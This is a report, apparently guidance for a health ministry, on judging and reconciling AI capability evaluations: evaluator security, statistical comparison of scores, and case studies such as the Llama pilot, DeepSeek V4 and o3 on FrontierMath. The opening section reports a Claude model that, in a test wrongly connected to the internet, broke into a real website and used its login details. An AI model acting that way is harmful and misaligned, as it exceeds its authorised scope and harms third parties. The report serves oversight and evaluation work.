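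Irregular's test was supposed to have no internet access, and the models were told they had none, but a configuration mistake connected them. One fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. The model broke into that website, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise, and then found and used the site's login details.

AISI chose to take a risk and watched the results, whereas Irregular believed that its test was isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four break-ins by Claude models in misconfigured tests from a single partner, which IT Brief New Zealand identifies as Irregular. One happened in January, but nobody noticed it until August. That delay is more worrying than the misconfiguration as a sign of the evaluator's competence, because any evaluator can misconfigure a test, but a routine check should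 have found this mistake. The check could be a script, written in minutes, that tries to reach an outside address before every run.

The ministry can ask an evaluator how it confirms isolation, who watches the network traffic, who can stop a run, and how long its last breach went unnoticed. Admitting to problems should count in the evaluator's favour. METR (2026) volunteered that attackers stole a key for using public models in March, and probed its systems in May and found an endpoint exposed by mistake. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, and it increased its spending on security. An evaluator that holds secret tasks and has access to unreleased models, but reports no incidents, may not be looking for them.

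### Is an independent outsider better than a skilled insider?

Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* describes a workshop where Rumman Chowdhury, head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, objected that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", which can bias the results. Brundage and colleagues write that self-checking has a poor record in other industries.

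Insiders have advantages, though. They know the model, can fine-tune it and don't have to stop after ten days. They can also search on a scale that no outsider has publicly matched. After finding the January break-in, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) accordingly presents outside assessments as a way to confirm developers' results and add expertise.

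An invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. If it does, the developer would find the ability 90% of the time, but would report only 80% of what it finds. An outsider always reports what it finds. Neither raises false alarms, and whichever one tests the model reports no danger.

| Who reports no danger | Chance of finding and reporting the ability | Remaining chance that the model has it |
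|---|---|---|
| Outsider using the public product | 50% | 11% |
| Developer | 72% | 7% |
| Outsider with the developer's access and skill | 90% | 2% |

The mostly honest developer gives better reassurance than the outsider with poor access, unless the developer would report fewer than about 56% of the dangers it finds. Once the outsider can test as well as the developer can, independence decides which of them gives better reassurance.

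Nobody knows the true reporting rate. Epoch AI has compared developers' published scores with its own, and METR thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence on Opus 4.6 clearly. But a developer that expects METR to read its unredacted report has a reason to be careful, so an accurate report is weak evidence of what it would publish without inspection. Outsiders can also improve an insider's work just by asking to see it. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the January break-in, and its staff found the overlooked transcripts only while gathering records for METR.

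The ministry can be less demanding when a result goes against the interests of whoever reports it. If a developer admits that its model helps beginners make a pathogen, the ministry has little need for an outsider to confirm this before it acts. It should be stricter about a high score on a mathematics test, which helps to sell the product. A developer that reports a powerful cyberattack by its model is both admitting a danger and advertising the model's capability, so the ministry should still ask for the log.

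## Deciding whether two results agree

Sometimes the health ministry has results for the same model from two institutions. The scores will almost never be identical, so the ministry has to judge whether chance could explain the gap and whether a gap of that size matters to its decision.

### Three institutes test one model

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes ran the same public benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with published weights. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes this pilot, the network's first joint exercise. The members wanted to learn how to test together, so the scores are little help in judging how dangerous the model is. The model is also old now, and the members knew at the time that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy for it. But the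 pilot is a rare published case of institutes working out why their scores differed.

One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the US and Singapore used the same eight. Singapore's first score was 89.9%, the UK's 94.8% and the US's 96.4%. The teams then shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to differences in parsing (how a program picks the final answer out of the model's text) and in the number of tokens they allowed for reasoning. After the teams fixed the code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

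The scores differed more on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. Its F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer the model gave.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

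This time the institutes had deliberately chosen different prompts to see how much the choice mattered, and the US institute had spent extra time improving its own. There was no fault to fix, and all three scores can be right for the prompts used.

### Standard error, z and E<sub>n</sub>

The standard error of a score is the typical amount by which it would change if the evaluator repeated the test with a new set of similar questions. For questions that are simply right or wrong, it is

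SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions, so the US score of 96.4% has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points and the UK score of 94.8% has one of 0.6.

The pilot's report gives the scores as 96.4 ± 0.5 and 94.8 ± 0.6 without explaining the ± sign. The calculation indicates that it means one standard error. A 95% confidence interval is almost twice as wide, at 1.96 standard errors on each side. If the ministry mistook the reported ranges for 95% confidence intervals, it would think the scores were almost twice as precise as they are.

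To compare two scores, the ministry can divide the difference by the combined standard error:

*z* = (96.4 − 94.8) / √(0.5² + 0.6²) = 1.6 / 0.78 ≈ 2.0

If only chance separated the two scores, *z* would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time.

Testing laboratories often use a similar measure called E<sub>n</sub>, which divides the difference by the combined 95% uncertainties. Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet for analytical laboratories, counts a result as acceptable if E<sub>n</sub> is between −1 and 1. The 95% uncertainties here are 0.98 and 1.18, so

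E<sub>n</sub> = 1.6 / √(0.98² + 1.18²) ≈ 1.04

This is *z* divided by 1.96, so the two measures lead to the same conclusion. However, laboratories use "z score" for a different calculation, in which the organiser of the exercise sets the expected variation. Their equivalent of the *z* above is the zeta score. Eurachem treats a zeta score of up to 2 as acceptable, between 2 and 3 as a warning, and 3 or more as unacceptable.

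By these rules, the US and UK scores just barely disagree, but rounding alone could reverse that. The unrounded gap could be anywhere from 1.5 to 1.7 points, which would put *z* between about 1.9 and 2.1, so the ministry should treat an E<sub>n</sub> of 1.04 as borderline. Singapore's first score disagrees with the US score much more clearly. Its standard error would be about 0.8, which gives a *z* of 6.7 and an E<sub>n</sub> of 3.4. After the correction, *z* falls to 0.3.

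E<sub>n</sub> can be high even if no one made a mistake. The US and UK scores on SQuAD2.0 have an E<sub>n</sub> of 9.6, and the difference in prompts is enough to explain it.

Published standard errors can also be too small. The formula assumes that every question is independent, but reading tests ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get them all wrong. When Miller (2024) allowed for this in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, the standard error on the DROP reading benchmark rose from 0.44 to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40–60% too small. If the pilot's standard errors were 40% too small, the *z* for the US and UK GSM8K scores would be only 1.2. The SQuAD2.0 gap would remain clear even if the standard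 errors tripled.

### Comparing results question by question

Both institutes used the same questions, but the calculation above treats each as having drawn its own. An unusually hard set would have lowered both scores, so luck in the choice of questions can't explain the gap between them, yet that luck makes up much of the standard error.

Miller recommends a paired comparison instead: subtract one result from the other on every question, then calculate the standard error of those differences. With right-or-wrong questions, only those on which the institutes disagree affect the answer:

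*z* ≈ (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

where *b* is the number of questions that only the first institute's run got right and *c* is the number that only the second's did.

The pilot's report gives totals but not results for each question. From the percentages, the model got about 48 questions wrong in the US run and 69 in the UK run. The paired result depends on how many of these were the same questions:

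| Questions wrong in both runs | Right only in the US run | Right only in the UK run | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (about what chance would produce) | 67 | 46 | 2.0 |
| 38 | 31 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 48 | 21 | 0 | 4.6 |

Two runs of the same model probably fail on many of the same questions. If so, the disagreement between the US and UK results is clearer than it appears from the published figures. The ministry should therefore ask both institutions for their results on each question. These would show more precisely whether the two results agree, and which logs to read first.

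NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, also distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The usual standard error suits the wider population but is too large for the benchmark's own questions. The difference between two scores can therefore be statistically significant for those questions but not for the wider population. The ministry should compare accuracy on the benchmark's own questions to find out whether two institutes' procedures give the same result, and use the estimate for the wider population to predict how the model will do on new problems.

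If the institutions used different private tasks, the ministry can't pair the results and has to use the first formula.

### Variation within and between laboratories

One pair of scores can't establish how closely two institutions usually agree. The international standard for this is ISO 5725, and its first part, ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, describes each result as the sum of three parts:

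result = *m* + *B* + *e*

where *m* is the general average, *B* is the laboratory's own bias and *e* is the random error in a single run. The variance of *e* is the within-laboratory, or repeatability, variance *s*<sub>r</sub>². The variance of *B* is the between-laboratory variance *s*<sub>L</sub>². Added together, they give the reproducibility variance *s*<sub>R</sub>².

To measure *s*<sub>r</sub>² and *s*<sub>L</sub>², every laboratory runs the same test several times. The variance among each laboratory's runs, averaged across laboratories, gives *s*<sub>r</sub>². The variance of the laboratories' averages, minus *s*<sub>r</sub>²/*n*, gives *s*<sub>L</sub>², where *n* is the number of runs at each laboratory.

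Results can vary much more between laboratories than within one. In *Results of an interlaboratory method performance study* (Weigel, Peters and colleagues, 2017), laboratories measured silver particles in chicken meat using the same written procedure. Each laboratory's repeat measurements of particle diameter varied by about 5% in one sample and 2% in the other, but results from different laboratories varied by about 14% and 25%. A laboratory that judged its accuracy by repeating its own test would have greatly overestimated it.

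In the Llama pilot, each institute reported only one score on GSM8K, so the standard errors serve as a rough substitute for within-laboratory variation. The table gives standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) in percentage points.

| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Scores (Singapore, UK, US) | 89.9, 94.8, 96.4 | 96.2, 94.8, 96.4 |
| Within laboratories (*s*<sub>r</sub>) | 0.6 | 0.5 |
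| Between laboratories (*s*<sub>L</sub>) | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Reproducibility (*s*<sub>R</sub>) | 3.4 | 0.9 |

Correcting the fault removed over 95% of the between-laboratory variance. Rerunning Singapore's code unchanged could not have revealed the fault. The within-laboratory figures are probably too high because they include chance variation from the choice of questions, and all three institutes used the same questions.

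Three laboratories are far too few to estimate these figures well. After the correction, the 95% confidence interval for the reproducibility standard deviation runs from about 0.5 to 5.5 points. The ministry therefore couldn't predict whether a fourth institute's result would be within one point of the others or within ten. If ten laboratories had produced the same estimate, the interval would be about 0.6 to 1.6 points.

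ISO's method also assumes that every laboratory measures the same item in exactly the same way. The SQuAD2.0 scores don't meet this assumption because the institutes deliberately chose different prompts. A between-laboratory variance calculated from them would reflect differences in prompting as well as competence.

The ministry should compare scores before it compares verdicts. With a pass mark of 95.5% on GSM8K, the model would pass in the US and fail in the UK, even though the scores are only 1.6 points apart. Disinfectant tests can also give conflicting verdicts near the pass mark. Roesch, Rausch and colleagues (2026), in *How many laboratories are necessary?*, used trials in which many laboratories tested the same products. In one trial, a second laboratory would have confirmed a first one's "effective" verdict only 30% of the time under conditions near the pass mark, compared with 85%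 under conditions where the product was clearly effective.

### When a test finds no difference

Epoch AI ran one model from each of eight developers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and compared the results with published scores. The standard errors below are for Epoch AI's own scores.

| Model | Published score | Independent score | Standard error | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
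| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.0 |

None of the differences is significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overstatement is rare. This is good evidence against large exaggerations, such as adding ten points to a score, but weaker evidence against a small, consistent bias. Mistral had not published a score, so its row uses a third party's. In six of the other seven rows, the developer's figure is higher, and the average gap across the seven is 1.1 points. If the errors are independent, the standard error of that average is about 1 point. Chance could therefore explain the whole gap, but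 the developers could also be overstating their scores by up to 3 points on average.

Miller gives a formula for the smallest gap between two models that a test would detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level:

*δ* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √((*ω*² + *σ*<sub>A</sub>²/*K* + *σ*<sub>B</sub>²/*K*) / *n*)

Here *ω*² measures how much the gap between the models varies from question to question, *σ*<sub>A</sub>² and *σ*<sub>B</sub>² measure how much each model's answers to the same question vary, *K* is the number of times each model answers each question, and *n* is the number of questions. With 198 questions and plausible variances (*ω*² = 1/9 and *σ*<sub>A</sub>² = *σ*<sub>B</sub>² = 1/6), the smallest detectable gap is about 13 points if each model answers each question once and about 7.5 points if each answers ten times.

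When two institutions test the same model, *ω*² should be close to zero. Setting it to zero reduces the smallest detectable gap to about 11.5 points with one answer per question and 3.6 points with ten. A developer could therefore overstate a score by several points and still pass a single check on 198 questions.

The ministry needs an equivalence test to conclude that two results agree. Before seeing the results, it chooses a margin, which is the largest difference it could ignore. It then calculates the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the results. If the whole interval lies within the margin, the results are equivalent for the ministry's purpose. If the whole interval lies outside the margin, the results are not equivalent, and if the interval crosses the edge of the margin, the ministry can't tell. The last column below uses a margin of 4 points.

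| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval | Significant? | Equivalent within 4 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, US and corrected Singapore | 0.2 | −1.2 to 1.6 | No | Yes |
| GSM8K, US and UK | 1.6 | 0.1 to 3.1 | Just | Yes |
| GSM8K, US and first Singapore score | 6.5 | 4.6 to 8.4 | Yes | No |
| GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's GPT-5 score and the independent run | 1.2 | −3.1 to 5.5 | No | Can't tell |

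The difference between the US and UK scores is barely statistically significant, and it is small enough for a decision with a 4-point margin. The two GPT-5 scores are closer together, but the evidence that they agree is weaker. The interval for GPT-5 is also too narrow because it leaves out any random error in OpenAI's own score.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* fixes its equivalence margins in advance. It also compares two samples from the same model to check that the method finds no difference when there is none. An evaluator relying on another institution's results could ask that institution for the same check, which requires only running the test twice on the same model.

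### Ten attempts or fewer

The formulas so far assume fairly large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) advise against using them for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, because the error bars are usually too small. Most simulated cyberattacks involve only about ten attempts.

For example, one checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, and the other completed it in six of ten. The large-sample formula gives a *z* of 1.4 and a *p*-value of about 0.16. The *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the true success rates are equal. Fisher's exact test, which avoids the approximation by counting every way nine successes could fall among 20 attempts, gives a *p*-value of about 0.37.

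Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too cautious for small samples and prefer a Bayesian calculation of the probability that one rate is higher than the other. If every success rate is assumed to be equally likely beforehand, the probability that the second checkpoint has the higher rate is 90%. This does not contradict the *p*-value of 0.37, because the two numbers measure different things. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −12 to +60 percentage points, so the data are also compatible with almost anything from a slight decline to a huge improvement.

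An evaluator needs about 40 attempts on each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between scores of 30% and 60%. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that does this calculation. The software can also correct for errors that arise when many comparisons are made at once. Without that correction, eight comparisons of honest scores would produce at least one false alarm about a third of the time.

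The large-sample formula doesn't work when every attempt fails. With no successes in ten attempts, it gives a standard error of zero, which would mean the evaluator knew for certain that the model could never succeed. The correct one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/10</sup>, or 26%. If a second institute also records no successes in ten attempts under the same conditions, the ministry can combine the results, and the bound falls to 14%.

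If the second institute instead records three successes in ten, Fisher's test gives a *p*-value of 0.21, so the two results don't differ significantly. It would take five successes against none for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. But the three successes, if genuine, show that the model can carry out the attack.

### How large a partial rerun should be

If a full rerun costs too much, the ministry can pay for a spot check on some of the tasks. It first decides how large an overstatement would change its decision. For right-or-wrong tasks with individual results from both runs, Miller's method gives

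*n* = 7.85 × (*f* − *g*²) / *g*²

where *n* is the number of tasks to rerun, *g* is the gap to detect and *f* is the share of tasks on which the two runs would give different results if the gap were real. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², for an 80% chance of detection.

Suppose an institute reports a score of 60%, and two sound runs would differ on 5% of tasks, equally in both directions. If a fault had raised the score by 10 points, the runs would differ on about 15% of tasks. The ministry would then need 7.85 × (0.15 − 0.01) / 0.01, or about 110 tasks. If the institute shares only its average, the ministry has to replace the term in brackets with *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the true score if the fault is real, and needs more tasks:

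| Overstatement to detect | Tasks needed with individual results | Tasks needed with only the average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 780 |
| 10 points | 110 | 200 |
| 20 points | 40 | 50 |

Individual results save the ministry a lot of work if it is looking for a small overstatement, but hardly any if it is looking for a large one. The institute already has these results, so providing them may take no extra work.

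The table assumes that the ministry picks tasks at random from the whole benchmark. Taking them all from a few sources can make the check much less precise. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) studied this using SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. With 40 random tasks, the score had a standard deviation of 7.1 points, or a 95% margin of about ±14 points. With 20 tasks from each of two projects, the standard deviation rose to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks gave only about as much precision as 26 random ones.

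The loss is much greater when the tasks are near copies of one another. Qiu also tested a small model on GSM-Symbolic, which turns each school mathematics problem into a template and creates many versions by changing details such as the numbers. The standard deviation for 100 problems was 2.7 points when each came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten templates were used for ten problems each. An evaluator checking a cyber result should therefore prefer a few attempts on each of many networks to many attempts on one, unless its decision concerns that network alone.

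A spot check on a reported failure needs a different calculation, because the ministry is looking for a single success. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success when the true rate is *p*, it needs

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

attempts. That is 14 attempts for a true rate of 20%, 29 for 10%, 59 for 5% and 299 for 1%. At the average of $10 per attempt in AISI's study with Irregular, 29 attempts would cost about $290. The ministry can stop as soon as it confirms one genuine success.

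## Tracing a disagreement to its cause

When the gap between two scores is too large to be due to chance, the tests must have differed in some way. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) expresses a score as a function of the model, the benchmark and its version, the protocol (prompts and harness), the budget, the scorer and the date. A difference in any of these could explain the gap. The two evaluators can usually find the cause by making some quick checks, then swapping one element at a time between their tests.

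### Serving faults and missing runs

Both institutes should first confirm that they ran a working copy of the model. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, faults at hosting providers cause more evaluation errors than anything else, especially with new models. Some providers rejected requests and others cut answers short. One provider never received the correct reasoning setting for OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the model performed the same at the low, medium and high settings.

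GPQA Diamond is a good check for such faults because developers' scores on it have closely matched Epoch AI's. But its questions are short and need no tools, so it can miss faults that appear only in longer work. The developer MiniMax reported that scores on tau-bench, where the model deals with a simulated user, differed by 23 points depending on which programming interface the tester used. If the dispute is about a cyberattack, the check should include a public task that the model completes as an agent.

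Next, the institutes should exchange logs and compare their results task by task. Doing so was enough to find the parsing fault in the 2024 Llama pilot. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing such results routinely, since they can show when a score reflects formatting or contamination instead of ability.

The institutes should also count the runs that never finished. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3, at its highest reasoning setting, returned answers to only 37 of 100 abstract puzzles and got 82% of those right. An institute that counted the missing answers as failures would have reported 30%. The 82% figure is probably too high, because the puzzles o3 answered tended to be easier. ARC Prize kept the run off its leaderboard.

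### Swapping one element at a time

If the logs don't explain the gap, the institutes start swapping elements of their evaluations. The scorer is the easiest to swap, because each institute can rescore the other's saved answers without running the model again. Epoch AI rescored its own saved answers in January 2026 after finding a fault in its grader for one FrontierMath problem. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists five model configurations that gained credit for the problem this way. Swapping the checkpoint, harness or tasks, or raising the budget, requires new runs.

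In an invented example, institute A reports that a model completes 62% of a set of cyber tasks, and institute B reports 38%. Each institute then repeats its own test with one element taken from the other's test. The table assumes enough runs that chance hardly affects the results.

| Element borrowed | B's test with A's element | A's test with B's element |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 62% |
| Checkpoint | 38% | 62% |
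| Harness | 44% (+6) | 45% (−17) |
| Budget | 40% (+2) | 49% (−13) |
| Tasks | 38% | 62% |
| Scorer | 43% (+5) | 57% (−5) |

The scorer makes a difference of 5 points in both columns, so it accounts for 5 of the 24 points between the institutes. The checkpoint and the tasks account for none. The harness and the budget together must account for the other 19, yet B gained only 8 points when it used the other institute's harness and budget separately.

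The missing 11 points come from an interaction, meaning that the effect of one element depends on the other. For example, A's harness might compact the model's context when it fills up, while B's harness stops. B would then gain little from adopting only A's harness or only A's budget. If each institute had changed only the harness in its own setup, B might have concluded that A's harness added 6 points, while A would have concluded that it added 17. The institutes should report that the two elements together explain 19 points.

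Swapping from both ends takes ten extra scores, two of which need only rescoring. Testing every combination of the five elements would take 32.

Interactions this large are plausible. Epoch AI found that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15. An institute therefore can't correct one model's score using a harness effect measured on another.

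When both institutes keep their tasks secret, they may have to compare the two sets through other models that both have tested. Costa did this with seven models that METR had measured on versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its time-horizon test. The ratio of the new estimate to the old one grew with the model's time horizon, so a correction based on weak models would have been wrong for strong ones. Seven models are also too few for a precise conversion. Costa estimates that it would take about 31 to reliably detect a 10% distortion of this kind.

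### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight

In April 2026, CAISI tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) judged from DeepSeek's own figures that V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's tests, V4 performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), put the model's reasoning about 3 to 6 months behind the best models, which is a more modest claim than CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's data. DeepSeek's claim and CAISI's finding therefore differ by 2 to 5 months, rather than 6.

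CAISI got its estimate using item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who answer questions of varying difficulty. CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each task as a question. In the version it uses, the chance that a model solves a task is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ* − *δ*)</sup>)

where *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. A computer program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks, in this case for 35 models and 16 benchmarks. The method can also fill gaps. CAISI ran V4 on only some of the tasks in its hacking benchmark and used the fitted model to estimate a score for the whole set.

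CAISI reports ability on a points scale where each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time. CAISI converts points into months by plotting the abilities of the best American and Chinese models against their release dates, fitting a line to each group and measuring how far one line trails the other.

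The margin of error on V4's score is 28 points. If GPT-5 is about level with V4, the American models gained roughly 200 points in the six months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. At that rate, 28 points is less than a month of progress, so random error in the scores can't explain the disagreement.

A serving fault is also unlikely to explain the disagreement. CAISI ran the model on its own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and the model scored 90% on GPQA Diamond, close to the 90.1% that DeepSeek had reported. This doesn't rule out a fault that affects only long agent runs.

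The scores for V4 and Opus 4.6 point to the choice of benchmarks as the main cause:

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | V4 | Difference | In DeepSeek's report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles) | 63% | 46% | −17 | No |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 60% | 44% | −16 | No |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 46% | 32% | −14 | No |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 79% | 74% | −5 | Yes |
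| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91% | 90% | −1 | Yes |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95% | 96% | +1 | No |
| FrontierScience (science) | 72% | 74% | +2 | No |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 94% | 96% | +2 | No |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 97% | +5 | No |

V4 trails by an average of 16 points on the first three benchmarks and is slightly ahead on average on the other six. CAISI produced all nine results, so differences between its methods and DeepSeek's can't explain this pattern. DeepSeek's table also shows the two models close together, with V4 ahead on 8 of the 21 benchmarks that have scores for both. An evaluator who tested only mathematics and science would have agreed with DeepSeek.

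CAISI describes PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set as held-out and uncontaminated. V4's low scores on them could mean that exposure to public tests raised its other scores. They could also mean that V4 is weaker at these kinds of work. The hacking benchmark supports this second explanation, since CAISI later described it as public. To distinguish the two explanations, CAISI would need held-out tasks of the kind V4 does well on, such as new mathematics problems.

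The harness and the budget probably explain a smaller part of the disagreement. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 and CAISI measured 74%. CAISI notes that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its system prompt, harness and token budget. DeepSeek allowed up to 500 steps and 512,000 tokens of context. CAISI used a simple ReAct agent with a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens.

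CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains the weighting. An output token counts in full, each new input token counts as 0.23, and every input token counts as another 0.02 each time the model reads it. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens and receives 200,000 new ones, but reads 10 million in total because it rereads the session at every step. It has used 346,000 weighted tokens. CAISI's budget therefore allows more token use than a budget of the same size that counts every token equally, though it could still be too small for a long task.

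If CAISI's setup lowered every model's score equally, it would not affect comparisons between models. But Opus 4.6 scored about 2 points lower in CAISI's test than in DeepSeek's table, while V4 scored about 7 points lower. An interaction between the model and the harness could explain this difference, but with a standard error of nearly 3 points on V4's score, it could also be chance.

### Objections to CAISI's estimate

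DeepSeek could reply that CAISI chose its benchmarks too. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, so DeepSeek can't check the tasks. A chart in CAISI's report also shows DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks alongside only the CAISI benchmarks on which V4 lagged, leaving out the mathematics tests where it did well.

CAISI responds that it committed to its full suite in advance and did not select benchmarks based on results. The eight-month estimate uses the whole suite, so the selective chart does not affect it. This is a good answer to the charge that CAISI picked tests after seeing V4 fail them, but it doesn't show that the suite fairly represents what people use models for. A suite fixed in advance can still favour one country's models by accident. A dated public list of the benchmarks and their weights would let outsiders confirm the commitment.

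CAISI gives its five subject areas equal weight. ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract reasoning test in the table, so it appears to count as much as the three mathematics tests together. V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 4.8 points if the nine differences in the table are averaged equally, but by 7.7 points if they are averaged within each subject area first. Weighting the areas equally is reasonable because the mathematics tests are too easy to show much difference between these models, but the overall figure is of little use to a company that wants a model for mathematics.

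CAISI's version of item response theory gives each model a single ability score, so it predicts that Opus 4.6 will beat V4 on every benchmark, but V4 scored higher on four of the nine. Some of those leads are small enough to be due to chance, but a single score can't describe a model that is strong in mathematics and weak at hacking.

The method may also need more models than AI evaluators have. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated test results under 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks and found that the estimation methods fast enough for large benchmarks could rank models unreliably when there were few models or their abilities were unusually distributed. CAISI used 35 models. Its simple version of the method should help because it estimates fewer quantities than the alternatives, but it would be worth refitting the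 data without some of the models to see whether the lag stays near eight months.

### GLM-5.2

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, compares a developer's claim with independent results more directly. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, CAISI measured 41.7% for GLM-5.2 and 60.7% for Opus 4.8, and found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. The gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

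CAISI ruled out several other causes before publishing. It ran the model at 8-bit precision because Z.ai seems to do the same for its customers, and it reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics test. It also did what amounts to a prompt swap, and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% higher on mathematics with Z.ai's recommended prompt than without it. If CAISI had used only its own prompt, its scores would have differed from Z.ai's for a reason unrelated to the model.

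The cause of the coding disagreement is not yet known. Z.ai based its claim on standard public coding benchmarks, while CAISI's contrary evidence comes mainly from a private one, PortBench. The difference could come from contamination of the public benchmarks, a real weakness in GLM-5.2 at the kind of work PortBench tests, or a poor fit between the model and CAISI's harness. Running Z.ai's benchmarks in CAISI's harness would test the last explanation.

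A ministry worried about cyberattacks doesn't have to wait until the cause of the disagreement is found, because Z.ai had published no cyber scores for CAISI's results to contradict. CAISI tested hacking separately and found GLM-5.2 about as capable as Opus 4.6.

### o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known disagreement of this kind concerns o3's score on FrontierMath. OpenAI announced a score of over 25% in December 2024. It released o3 to the public in April 2025, and on 18 April Epoch AI published a score of about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, pointed out at the time that both the model and the test could have changed between the two results.

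OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the one it had previewed in December, and that the product did not offer the preview's level of computing power. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had said in December that the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", as quoted in *Nobody's Perfect*. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI later explained that the company had made the released model cheaper to run and more generally useful, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. The problems may have differed too. Epoch AI used 290 and believes OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180.

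| Possible cause | Did it differ? | Effect on the FrontierMath score |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Yes, OpenAI confirmed it | Not measured |
| Computing power | Yes, OpenAI confirmed it | Not measured, but probably large |
| Problems | Probably | Not measured, but probably too small to explain the whole gap |
| Harness | Epoch AI suggested it | Not measured |

If the later set of 290 problems contained all 180 earlier ones, the added problems can explain only part of the gap between the 25% and 10% scores. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers, and a model that solved only those 45 would still score 15.5% on the larger set.

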